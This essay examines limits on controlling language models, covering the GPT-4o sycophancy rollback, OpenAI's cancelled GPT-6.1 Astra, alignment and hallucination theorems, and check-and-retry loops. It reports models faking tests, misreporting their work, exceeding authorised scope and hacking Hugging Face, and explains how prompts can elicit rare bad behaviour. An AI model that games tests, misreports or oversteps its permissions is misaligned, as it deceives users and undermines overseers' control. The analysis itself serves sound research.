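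OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. The new version did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. The user trial was weak evidence, because OpenAI judged it partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings it had used as a reward. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process and decided to go ahead.

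By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night, which it says removed much of the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. Swapping the weights was the right repair for a model-level failure, but OpenAI could do it without knowing which change had caused the problem. Its explanations stayed tentative. On 29 April it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), and three days later it wrote that each of the changes may have played a part.

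### Why training one behaviour changes others

Developers can reward only what a person or a program can score, and the score is always a proxy for what they want. A thumbs-up stands in for a helpful answer, and a passed test for working code. MIRI cites Anthropic's finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet often faked tests on hard coding problems. One user reported that it apologised when caught, then went back to cheating in places that were harder to spot. MIRI treats this as a sign of growing deception, but rewarding a model for passing tests could produce the same behaviour, because a fake that passes gets the same reward as a real solution. The models that Pyatkin and colleagues trained to satisfy checkable rules did something similar, though more innocent, when they followed the rules at the expense of the recipe.

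Better proxies help, but they don't solve a second problem, which is that all of a model's behaviours come from the same weights. Suppose a training step of size $\eta$ moves the weights in the direction that increases behaviour $A$ fastest. For a small step, another behaviour $B$ changes by approximately

$\Delta B \approx \eta\,\nabla A \cdot \nabla B$

where $\nabla A$ and $\nabla B$ are the directions in which the weights would have to move to increase each behaviour fastest. $B$ stays the same only if the two directions are at right angles. Writing in French and adding numbers may come close to that. Accepting a user's correction and accepting a user's delusion probably don't, because both involve giving way to what the user says.

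Developers can measure such side effects only in behaviours they have thought to test. They can also miss problems that appear only when several changes are combined. OpenAI often tests many minor adjustments separately and then builds one model with all of them. Ten adjustments can be switched on or off in 1,024 combinations, far too many to train and test.

### A model that OpenAI decided not to release

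OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. The company wanted a model that could finish difficult tasks with less help and without "laziness", its term for giving up at the first obstacle. On 28 September it announced that it wouldn't release the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision in an interview with the *Wall Street Journal*, republished by Mint as *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*.

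The model was less lazy than its predecessor but worse in two ways. It sometimes misreported what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking the user for permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. OpenAI calls the second problem a failure of "scope authorization", which means staying within what the user has allowed.

Only weeks earlier, GPT-6 Astra had seemed good at staying in scope. OpenAI reported that in a test with difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* credits improvements at several stages, from the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. A zero on one company-built test doesn't prove that the behaviour was gone. If the test had 100 cases, a model that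 breaks the limit 3% of the time would still get a perfect score about once in 20 runs. But the drop from 48% is large, and it makes the later regression more striking.

Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and persisting "even when it hits friction". Suppose the contract company asks an agent to fetch a missing appendix from a supplier's website. The agent should try again if the site times out, but stop and report back if the site asks for a password it hasn't been given. Getting past either obstacle finishes the job, so an agent rewarded only for finishing jobs would get the same reward in both cases. Training against laziness could then easily make the agent less likely to respect limits as well, unless the reward distinguishes technical faults from missing permissions.

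OpenAI hasn't confirmed that this is what happened. When it made the announcement, it still had to look for the root cause, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. It plans to keep the same base model (the model produced by pretraining) for later versions of GPT-6 and to use reinforcement learning that rewards the right behaviour. This suggests that OpenAI expects to fix the fault through post-training.

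### How much the repairs prove

An obvious reply to all this is that the companies found these faults and dealt with most of them, some very quickly.

| Case | Cause named by the developer | What the developer did | Time until the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse answers from Claude | Routing, a server setting and a compiler bug | Corrected the software | 8 days to 6 weeks |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | Old instructions, though Musk also blamed the foundation model | Removed the instructions | 16 hours until xAI disabled the bot |
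| ChatGPT's flattery | A mix of training changes, including a reward from user feedback | Restored the old weights | About 5 days |
| ChatGPT's em dashes | None in Altman's announcement | Made custom instructions work | Unknown |
| GPT-6.1 Astra leaving its scope | None yet | Cancelled the release | Not repaired |

The record partly supports this reply. In April 2025 OpenAI released a model despite its testers' doubts. Afterwards it promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence was hard to quantify. Seventeen months later it blocked one, shortly before its annual conference for developers, where it has often launched new products. MIRI's claim that developers can only patch what they find fits the changes to Grok 4 quite well. It doesn't fit the Claude bugs, which Anthropic traced to particular pieces of software, but those bugs were in ordinary code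 rather than in the weights.

The reply is weaker where the developer fixed the problem by falling back on an older model. OpenAI did this both when it wanted a model that learned from its users and when it wanted one that didn't give up. Being able to withdraw a model is a valuable kind of control, but a developer can have it and still be unable to get the behaviour it wanted.

These five famous failures are only the ones somebody noticed, so we can't infer from them how many similar faults remain. Anthropic's routing error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests for more than three weeks before the load change made it worse. An engineer who checked 100 random requests in that period would have had a 45% chance of seeing no misrouted ones, and might not have recognised one if it had appeared. A rarer fault, or one that people enjoy as some enjoyed the flattery, could last much longer.

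Cancelling a release also protects only the people who would have used the model. According to Mint, many of the known incidents with OpenAI's agents involved internal models that the company never meant to release. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of those agents hacked into the AI company Hugging Face when they were supposed to be completing a cybersecurity test.

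## Mathematical limits on control and what they assume

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't show whether any model can be persistent and still stay within its scope. Faults in past models can't answer that question, because later models may not have them. Some researchers have therefore tried to prove that developers can't eliminate certain failures. A theorem can apply to models that nobody has built yet, but only if they meet its assumptions, and its definition of "failure" may differ from a user's.

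### A rare behaviour and the prompt that brings it out

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked whether users can make a model behave badly if it nearly always behaves well. They gave every sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for some behaviour, such as politeness, and judged a model by the average score of the next sentence it writes. They then described the model as a mixture of two components:

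$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$

The component $P_-$ behaves badly, the component $P_+$ behaves well, and $\alpha$ is the weight of $P_-$ before anyone enters a prompt. If $\alpha$ is one in a million, about one unprompted text in a million comes from $P_-$.

The proof uses the same arithmetic as a doctor updating a diagnosis. If a symptom is a thousand times more common with one disease than with another, seeing it multiplies the odds of the first disease by a thousand. Each sentence in the prompt likewise shifts the odds between the two components. A thousandfold shift turns odds of one in a million into one in a thousand, and a second one makes the odds even. If sentences can keep multiplying the odds by at least some fixed factor above one, they will eventually outweigh any starting value of $\alpha$ above zero.

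The theorem gives a length, in sentences, at which some prompt is certain to succeed:

$\dfrac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\dfrac{1}{\alpha} + \log\dfrac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$

Here $\beta$ measures how different the two components remain, as a KL divergence per sentence, so each sentence multiplies the odds by roughly $e^\beta$. The bad component's average score is at most $\gamma$, a negative number, whatever the prompt. After the prompt, the whole model's average score is below $\gamma + \epsilon$, so a smaller $\epsilon$ means the model behaves more closely like its bad component. The logarithms are natural.

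For models of the Llama family, Wolf and colleagues estimated $\log(1/\alpha)$ at 18 to 30 and $\beta$ at 5 to 20. For the rarest bad component in that range, with a weight of about one in 10 trillion, the smallest $\beta$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives (30 + 2.3 + 1.4)/5 = 6.7, so a prompt of seven sentences is enough. If further training made the bad component another thousand times rarer, the prompt would need only 1.4 more sentences. Having the model write 1,000 answers and choosing the best-behaved one would also add 1.4 sentences.

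Other defences help more. If the operator adds a system prompt that encourages good behaviour, the length of the user's text needed to overcome it grows in proportion to the system prompt's length. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies count as evidence for the good component, so the user has to write more to outweigh them.

### Whether trained models are mixtures of this kind

Wolf and colleagues divide a model's probability distribution into a good and a bad component, which they suggest thinking of as different sources of training text. Any distribution can be divided into two parts, so the division itself is not a strong assumption. The theorem's stronger assumptions are that the bad component behaves badly after every possible prompt, and that it remains distinguishable from the good one however long the text gets. Together, they require bad behaviour to persist once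 it starts.

The theorem doesn't apply to every behaviour with a probability above zero, because a model can behave badly without meeting these assumptions. For example, a model might write a rude sentence one time in a thousand, at random, regardless of what came before. No prompt can make it ruder. The chance of two rude sentences in a row is one in a million, and of three, one in a billion, so no fixed $\alpha$ could describe a component that is always rude.

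Real models depend more on earlier text than that and tend to continue in its manner, as Grok did in hateful threads. Wolf and colleagues tested their theory on Llama 2 13B chat, an open-weight model from 2023, using mild behaviours such as agreeableness. The model's behaviour changed after about three sentences, close to the theory's estimate. But nobody knows how to extract a model's true components, so the researchers used separately fine-tuned models as stand-ins. The test shows that one chat model responded much as a mixture would, but it doesn't establish that every post-trained model must.

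Post-training could in principle teach a model to return to good behaviour after any text, which would violate the assumption of persistence. Nobody has shown that it does. Wolf and colleagues found signs of the opposite, since $\beta$ was about five times higher for the chat model than for the version without post-training. They conjecture that post-training made the bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out.

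The theorem covers a model with fixed weights and no product built around it. An operator can cap the length of prompts, but a cap of seven sentences would exclude nearly every contract. A mask can set a token's probability to exactly zero, which a softmax never does, but it works only for behaviour that particular tokens define. For other behaviour, the contract company shouldn't assume that a model is safe from a supplier's wording just because bad behaviour was extremely rare in training. According to Slashdot's *A Fundamental Flaw Leaves LLMs Strikingly Vulnerable To Attack*, researchers at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning went further and argued from experiments that training can never make models fully secure, because models can't reliably tell who is giving them instructions.

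### Rules that apply to the whole answer

Suppose the contract company asks a model for a list of payments from a contract that add up to exactly €10,000. Checking the list takes a few seconds of addition. Writing it is harder, because the first payment works only if some combination of the others makes up the difference, and a contract with 40 payments has about a trillion combinations. The model has to output the first payment after a limited amount of computation.

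Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) proved a formal version of this difficulty in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*. Autoregressive models, which include language models, write each token based on the tokens before it. The paper proves that for some sets of texts, a program can quickly check whether a text belongs to the set, but no standard autoregressive model can give a positive probability to all the texts in the set and no others.

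The proof uses logical formulas. A text is valid if it consists of a formula followed by a list of true and false values that satisfy it. Checking such a list is quick, but computer scientists know of no quick way to find one for every formula, and most believe that none exists. Adding a new variable $A$ to a difficult formula $F$ gives the formula "$A$ is false, or $F$ holds". This new formula always has a solution, because $A$ can be false, but it has a solution in which $A$ is true only if $F$ has a solution. So if a model writes only valid texts and can write all of them, the probability it gives to "true" as the value of $A$ is above zero exactly when $F$ has a solution. The model would then solve the hard problem in the time it takes to compute one token.

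The theorem assumes that no quick solution exists even with the help of stored numbers whose quantity grows only moderately with the length of the problem (NP ⊄ P/poly). A model's weights are such numbers, so more training data or more computing power during training wouldn't help. Approximating the probabilities doesn't help either, because Lin and colleagues proved that even getting within a constant factor of the right ones is too hard.

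However, the limit appears only as problems grow, so a model could still handle every case up to a certain length. A contract with 40 payments may be well below that length. Lin and colleagues also didn't know whether the limit affects most sets of quickly checkable texts or only unusual ones.

Later results are closer to what developers ask for. A developer can enforce a rule by discarding every model answer that breaks it. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves that, for some models and rules, no efficient autoregressive model can produce exactly the answers that remain. The proof assumes that P ≠ NP, which means that some problems are quick to check but slow to solve.

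*Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) considers rules such as rhyme, metre and fixed endings. Getting the correct probabilities under such a rule requires summing over possible continuations, a step that token masking skips. Computing this sum exactly for every model is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, even if the rule only requires a summary of a set length to end with the word "termination". Exact methods exist for models in which each word depends only on the one before it, but a language model's next word can depend on all the words before it.

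### What reasoning adds

The usual reply to these results is that a model can work through a problem before answering. If a reasoning model writes 5,000 tokens before its answer, it has 5,000 more rounds of computation and can read what it has written. It could try combinations of payments, discard those that fail and then write the list.

Lin and colleagues had considered this possibility and proved that autoregressive models with hidden intermediate symbols can reproduce any set of texts whose validity is quick to check with a suitable hint, such as a solution to the formula. They also proved that the intermediate symbols add no power if they all come after the answer, which fits the practical advice to reason first and format later. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) shows that even a model that looks at only a few tokens at a time can carry out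 any computation that a computer can, provided it can keep writing and its decoding can sometimes add two tokens in one step. If every step removes one token from the working text and adds only one, the model's memory never grows and it loses this ability.

But the first of these results lets the model choose the problem as well as the solution, which can be much easier than solving a given problem. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A program could write a true sentence like this by picking two primes and multiplying them. A model that receives the number in its prompt has to factor it, and no known method for ordinary computers is fast enough when the primes are very large. Reasoning helps as long as the model can do enough of it. Beyond that point, ordinary software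 can't do the task either, so it makes little sense to blame the language model.

Cao and Vempala's main theorem is more encouraging. It applies to models trained only to predict the next token. If such a model is large enough and training brings its prediction error close to the minimum for its size, a small network that examines $k$ tokens at a time can hardly distinguish the model's text from the training text, however long the documents are. So if the training text follows a rule that a small network can check within $k$ tokens, the model should break that rule only slightly more often than the training text does.

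The proof concerns recurrent networks, an older design than the one behind today's leading models. It limits the model's size, but its bound on computing time can grow exponentially with $k$, so the theorem doesn't contradict the results on hard problems. It also guarantees only that the output matches the training text, so if the contracts in that text contain mistakes, a perfect imitation will contain mistakes too.

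### A wrong answer somewhere

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) argues for the claim in its title with a technique that the mathematician Georg Cantor used to prove that some infinite sets are larger than others. The table illustrates the idea with three models that answer yes-or-no questions.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
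| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| "Truth" | no | yes | no |

The last row reverses each answer on the diagonal, in bold, so model 1 is wrong on question 1, model 2 on question 2 and model 3 on question 3. The same construction works for an infinite list of models and questions, as long as a program can generate the list. The list can include every stage of each model's training. If every model appears in it infinitely many times, each one is wrong on infinitely many questions. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) adapts the argument to models that choose answers at random, by setting the correct answer to anything except the model's most probable one.

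The "truth" in this proof is a function that the mathematician builds to contradict the models. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) states the necessary premise that such a function can be defined outside the set of models. The construction doesn't involve facts such as Richard Feynman's birthplace or the penalty in clause 8. If a database or a pocket calculator were added to the list of models, the same reasoning would show that it is wrong too. The theorem therefore can't explain why language models invent more facts than databases do.

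Infinitely many errors can still be a tiny share of all answers. There are infinitely many square numbers, but only 1,000 of the first million whole numbers are squares, and the share keeps falling as the range grows. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) addresses both the number of errors and their share. It strengthens the theorem by constructing a single ground truth on which every language model is wrong infinitely often, and describes this as the worst case.

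Another assumption is that a model must give a definite answer to every question. If "I don't know" were always acceptable, no truth function could make that reply wrong, and a model that always gave it would never hallucinate. Such a model would be useless, so the practical question is how many questions a model can answer before it starts to hallucinate.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) uses a statistical argument that is closer to practice to derive a minimum hallucination rate for models that predict text well, even under ideal conditions. Suppose the next words in a text are a stranger's birthday. A good predictor that doesn't know the date has to spread its probability over the whole year, so a date drawn from its predictions will almost always be wrong. The argument applies to models used purely to predict text, but post-training can teach an assistant to admit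 that it doesn't know.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that current methods teach models to guess rather than admit ignorance. They trace hallucinations to a simpler failure, the inability to tell false statements from true ones, and attribute their persistence after post-training to the way tests are scored. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would lose 0.6 points on average, and guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 50%. Kalai and colleagues want the leading benchmarks to change their scoring, because adding another test for hallucination would leave the incentive to guess in place.

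The contract company could apply this to its own tests. If it chooses a model by counting correct labels on its 200 old contracts, it may pick the one that guesses best. It may choose a model that sends more contracts to the lawyer but misleads fewer customers if it allows the label "unclear" and subtracts points for wrong labels. The theorems allow either choice, because they don't determine how often a model has to guess.

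### How much reward training can buy

The limits so far concern what a finished model can do. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, a paper from Apple, instead calculate how much post-training can improve a model's behaviour while keeping it close to the base model it started from. Developers want to stay close because a model that changes too much may lose general abilities. A common way to do this is to look for the model $\pi$ that maximises

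$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})$

where $r$ is the reward for an answer and $\lambda$ is the price of moving away from the base model. The best solution has been known for some time. It multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and scales the results so that they add up to 1.

The new result follows in two steps. Rearranging the solution gives $r = \lambda \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{base}})$ plus a constant. Averaging this over the new model's answers, averaging it over the base model's answers and subtracting removes the constant, which leaves

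$\text{gain in reward} = \lambda\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{base}}\,\|\,\pi)\right]$

Earlier work had given only an upper bound, based on the square root of the first divergence. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also rewrote the formula for the gain so that a developer can estimate the limit before training starts, using only the base model's answers and their rewards. About a thousand answers per prompt were usually enough.

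They compared three methods against this limit on two tasks, writing safe answers with a 7-billion-weight model and summarising Reddit posts with a 1-billion-weight model. Best-of-N, which generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, came close to the limit throughout. PPO and GRPO, two popular forms of reinforcement learning, gained only a fraction of the possible reward. For these models, the shortfall came from the training methods, so better methods could still close it. Best-of-N is an expensive alternative, because the customer may have to pay for hundreds of answers to get one.

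All this assumes that the reward is correct. For example, a base model might answer honestly 25% of the time, flatter the user 74% of the time and confidently invent something 1% of the time. A correct reward gives 1 to honesty and 0 to the rest. A flawed reward is the same except that it gives 2 to inventions. The table uses the formula to show the best solution under each reward.

| Price of distance (λ) | Honest answers, correct reward | Honest answers, flawed reward | Inventions, flawed reward |
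|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25% | 25% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 59% | 17% |
| 0.25 | 95% | 31% | 67% |

With the higher penalty λ, the flawed reward still more than doubles the share of honest answers. With the lower one, training exploits the error, which is known as reward hacking, and most answers are invented. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove more generally that an error in the reward enters the formula as $e^{\text{error}/\lambda}$, so the harder a developer pushes towards an imperfect reward, the more its errors matter.

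Averaging several reward models reduces the damage. The remaining gap shrinks with the square root of their number, so using four times as many models halves it. But the proof assumes that the models' errors average out, and the researchers leave systematic errors to future work. For example, a hundred reward models trained on ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings would probably all give higher scores to answers that agree with the user.

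As $\lambda$ gets smaller, the best solution puts nearly all its probability on the answers with the highest reward, however rare they were before. A developer with a perfect reward and no concern for the model's other abilities could make those answers as close to certain as they liked, so the result also doesn't show that control is impossible in the ordinary sense.

### What tests can't exclude

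Even a perfectly trained model would have to be tested, and the philosopher Marcus Arvan argues in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* that no amount of testing can establish that a model is aligned. In his example, a model might have learned either to always tell humans the truth or to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Every test before that date gives the same result under both rules. The date has passed, but the argument works with any later one.

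Arvan applies this to every goal developers might give a model, because there are always infinitely many rules that give the same results on all the tests so far but different results later. He also rejects research into what happens inside models as a solution, since it too provides only a limited amount of evidence.

The same logic applies to other software and to people. If an accounting program added correctly all last year, its record is equally consistent with a program that will keep adding correctly and with one that will stop next March. A new accountant's honest record is consistent with a plan to steal once the sums are large enough. Philosophers have long known that past observations never logically guarantee the next one, but people still rely on such records when they hire accountants. Two rules can fit the same tests without being equally likely, and a program usually won't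 contain a rule with an arbitrary date unless there is some special reason for it.

Arvan accepts the comparison with people. He thinks adequate behaviour is possible only the way societies achieve it with humans, through police, military and social practices that reward good conduct and deter bad. But the evidence that these practices work is also finite. If it is enough to call human behaviour adequate, finite evidence can be enough for a model too, so the argument rules out only certainty.

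There are still two reasons to worry more about models than about accounting software. The first is MIRI's point that nobody can yet read a large model's weights as a programmer reads software. The weights are a finite list of numbers, though, so whether researchers can learn to detect such a rule is a practical question that can't be settled by an argument about test results. The second is Arvan's point that models can sometimes recognise a test. A model might learn to behave better during one, whereas an accounting program would behave better during an audit only if someone had built that in.

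This also affects how much a company can infer from a clean test record. If the contract company runs 3,000 contracts without a failure, it can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, because a model with that rate would pass all 3,000 only about 5% of the time ($0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$). This holds only if the tests are a random sample of the cases the model will handle in use. No sample could contain Arvan's example, a model with power over humanity. For a model that lists risks in supplier contracts, last month's contracts are a reasonable sample of next month's until a supplier starts writing contracts with the model in mind.

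### Every input and the usual input

These results are easy to misread because reliability can mean two different things. Let $f(x)$ be the chance that a model fails on an input $x$, and $D(x)$ the share of requests that consist of that input. The two measures are

$\text{worst case} = \max_x f(x), \qquad \text{typical case} = \sum_x D(x)\,f(x)$

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* gives a minimum hallucination rate for the typical case, but only for pure text predictors. Wolf and colleagues' theorem and the diagonal proofs about hallucination concern the worst case. They show that some input has a high $f(x)$, but not how often that input occurs, $D(x)$. If one contract in ten million contained wording that misled the model, a company that checked 1,000 contracts a day would meet such a contract about once every 27 years, while a provider that handled a billion such requests a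 day would meet 100 a day.

These rates assume that the wording appears by accident. A supplier who wants to hide a penalty clause can search for wording that does this and put it in every contract, which makes a rare input common. The worst case therefore matters most when someone with a motive chooses the input. It also matters when even one failure would be unacceptable, as in MIRI's warnings about superintelligence.

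The original candidate for a fundamental limit was the impossibility of guaranteeing that no wording could ever mislead the model. Such a guarantee is possible for a program that ignores its input, such as one that lists the same three risks for every contract or the model that always answers "I don't know". Nobody knows how to give this guarantee for a model that has to respond to what the contract contains, and the theorem of Wolf and colleagues rules it out if the model has a persistent bad component.

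Conversely, frequent failures don't show that a mathematical limit is the cause. GPT-5.5 often failed in Vasileva's test when it had to follow several instructions at once, but none of these theorems implies that it had to fail, and its predecessors had done worse. If the contract company's software fails on one request in ten, the cause is much more likely to be in the model or the product than a mathematical limit, and someone may be able to fix it.

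## Getting reliable output by checking and retrying

A company can use an imperfect model if its software detects wrong answers and repeats the request. The contract company could parse each answer, count the risks and the words, and retry whenever a check fails. The model would make mistakes as often as before, but fewer would reach customers, who would sometimes wait a little longer for an answer.

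### The loop in practice

The software sends the request, and a program checks the answer against a list of rules. If the answer fails, the software sends the request again, usually with the faulty answer and an error message such as "expected 3 risks, got 4". After a fixed number of failures, it stops and either reports that it has no answer or passes the contract to a person. Developers sometimes have it show the latest attempt instead, which gives users an answer that failed the check.

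The loop is still necessary with constrained decoding, because a schema can't express every rule. For example, JSON Schema can't require that the "main risk" be one of the three risks listed elsewhere in the same answer, but ordinary code can check this in one line.

*Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) tested such a loop on nine OpenAI and Anthropic models. In each run, the model identified the people and things in a question, gathered facts, and then wrote an answer. The prompt described a schema for each of these three stages, and the software allowed up to three retries per stage. Only 75.7% of first attempts were valid, but 948 of the 973 runs completed all three stages.

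Nearly all the incomplete runs came from Claude Haiku 4.5. It put every one of its 475 first answers inside a code block, which the strict parser rejected. After receiving the error, it stopped doing this within two retries, and 451 of the 475 cases eventually passed. The other 24 failed because a text field was too long. The field had been too long from the start, but the parser had stopped at the code block and reported only invalid JSON. By the time the model received an error about length, it usually had one try left.

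Verma suggests removing the code block formatting first, then checking the contents and returning any error found there to the model, but hasn't tested whether this helps. Removing the formatting isn't enough by itself, since only 48% of the answers in code blocks were valid without it. With the loop, this model also needed 9.36 calls per completed run, compared with three if there had been no errors.

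Retrying silently, with the failed attempt left out of the prompt, sometimes works better than returning the error. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), the software already enforced the JSON format, and the remaining mistakes were requests that made no sense at that point in a task. Silent retries worked better because models often repeated an invalid request when it was left in the prompt. A model can easily act on "remove the code block", but it may simply continue from a faulty plan.

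Strong models usually need few retries to get the format right, though there are exceptions. *UnpredictaBench* (2026) resampled every unusable answer. On its real-world tasks, Llama-3.2-1B needed a retry on 68.6% of calls and GPT-5.4 on none. On text and code, however, Claude Sonnet 4.6 needed one on 10.9% of calls, which *UnpredictaBench* attributes to formatting habits rather than a lack of ability.

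### The arithmetic of retries

Suppose the model answers correctly 90% of the time, each try is independent, and the checker never makes a mistake. With up to three tries per request, the probability that all three fail is $0.1^3 = 0.001$, so 99.9% of requests get a correct answer. The average is only 1.11 calls per request, because 90% of requests need only one.

Now suppose the checker accepts every good answer but also 5% of bad ones. Out of 1,000 first tries, 900 are good and pass. Of the 100 bad ones, 5 pass, so 5 of the 905 accepted answers are bad, or about 0.55%. The other 95 requests get a second try, and the same share of the answers accepted then are bad. More retries leave fewer requests unanswered, but the share of bad answers among the accepted ones stays at about 0.55%.

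Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula. If $a$ is the chance that a try is both correct and accepted, and $s$ is the chance that it is accepted at all, the chance of ending up with a correct answer after $N$ tries is

$S_N = \dfrac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$

The part in brackets approaches 1 as $N$ grows, but $a/s$ doesn't change, so $a/s$ is the upper limit on how often the company gets a correct answer. In the example, $a$ is 0.9 and $s$ is 0.905, so the company gets a correct answer 99.36% of the time with three tries and at most 99.45% of the time with more. This limit depends on the model as well as the checker. If the model were right only 20% of the time, the same checker would accept 4 wrong answers for every 20 correct ones, and one accepted answer in six would be wrong.

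Repeated tries aren't independent either. The small open-weight model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one correct solution for 96% of them. Iyengar calculates from each problem's actual success rate that the figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems, however often it tries.

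This can make retries harmful when the checker is imperfect. A model with a 90% success rate might always succeed on nine contracts out of ten and always fail on the tenth. After one try, 0.55% of accepted answers are bad, as before. But each retry now goes to a contract the model can't handle and gives another bad answer a 5% chance of passing. After three tries, 1.6% of accepted answers are bad, and after ten, 4.3%.

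### What happened when the tests were imperfect

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same problem in computer code. People hoped at the time that a weak, cheap model could match a strong one by writing many programs and keeping one that passed the tests. The researchers used the ordinary tests from HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks, as the checker, then ran the accepted programs through much more thorough tests to see which ones worked.

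Weaker models more often wrote programs that passed the ordinary tests but failed the thorough ones. For several models, even the accepted programs were correct less often than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, so no number of retries could have made these models as accurate as GPT-4o. The share of accepted programs that were faulty also rose with the number of tries, because the easy tasks were solved early and the hard ones remained. If a faulty program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models compared, and it fell to zero if the harm was large enough.

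All those models are old, but the ceiling comes from arithmetic and applies to new ones too. Iyengar has since measured how often wrong programs pass HumanEval's ordinary tests. The rate rose with the model's ability, from 1.5% for the weak Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with what Stroebl and colleagues found, because they measured how many accepted programs were wrong. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its mistakes pass, while a weak one is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its mistakes pass. About 3% of the strong model's accepted programs are then wrong, compared with 12% of the weak model's. The strong model makes far fewer mistakes, but they are harder to catch, so a company should measure its checker again whenever it changes models.

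A checker can also reject good work. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real software bugs, one agent solved 32.5% of the issues with a single attempt at each. When a model discarded the attempts it doubted, the figure fell to 25.1%, because some good attempts were thrown out and the agent didn't try again. Iyengar recommends using a small sample with known answers to choose the number of tries and the strictness of the checker. Plans made this way came within 0.8 percentage points of the best available choice, while every fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one case.

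Stroebl and colleagues used tests written by people and left open what would happen with tests written by a model. *Verification Trap* (2026) examines one difficult case where the task description contains a false premise. Tests written by a model can then repeat the error, so the software picks a wrong program even when a correct one is available. Using 30 tests instead of 5 made almost no difference on an extended version of HumanEval and only a modest difference on MBPP.

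### A million moves without a mistake

Software can also take a vote among several answers, which requires no checker. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used this method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models had to write out the whole solution in one answer, and they mostly failed beyond five or six disks.

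The team split the puzzle into single moves and made separate calls to the model for each one. The prompt contained the rules, the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returned the next move and the new position, which the software put into the next prompt. The software collected at least three answers per move and accepted one once it was $k$ votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability $p$ and all its wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case, the right answer wins with probability

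$\dfrac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$

The model, gpt-4.1-mini, made roughly one mistake in 1,000 moves. The table shows what the formula gives for exactly that rate, assuming independent errors.

| Required lead ($k$) | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of 1,048,575 correct moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

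With a lead of three, the system solved the puzzle without a mistake.

The software also discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or had the wrong format. In trials, long answers were wrong about 10% of the time, because the model's reasoning had become muddled and repetitive. Discarding badly formatted answers, rather than repairing them, also reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Verma suggests the opposite for code blocks, but Haiku 4.5 used a code block every time, so discarding those answers would have left none. A format error is a warning sign when the model normally gets the format right.

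One move needed 18 votes, and both of the sample wrong answers the team published for it misread which end of a list was the top of a peg. Errors like this, which recur when the model gets the same prompt, are the main threat to the method, because voting works only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. On MATH, the most common answer from Llama-3-8B-Instruct is right for about 43% of the problems, although the model produces at least one correct answer for 98% of them if it tries often enough.

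The run took more than three million calls. Meyerson and colleagues estimate the cost of such a system as

$\dfrac{c\,s\,k}{v\,(2p-1)}$

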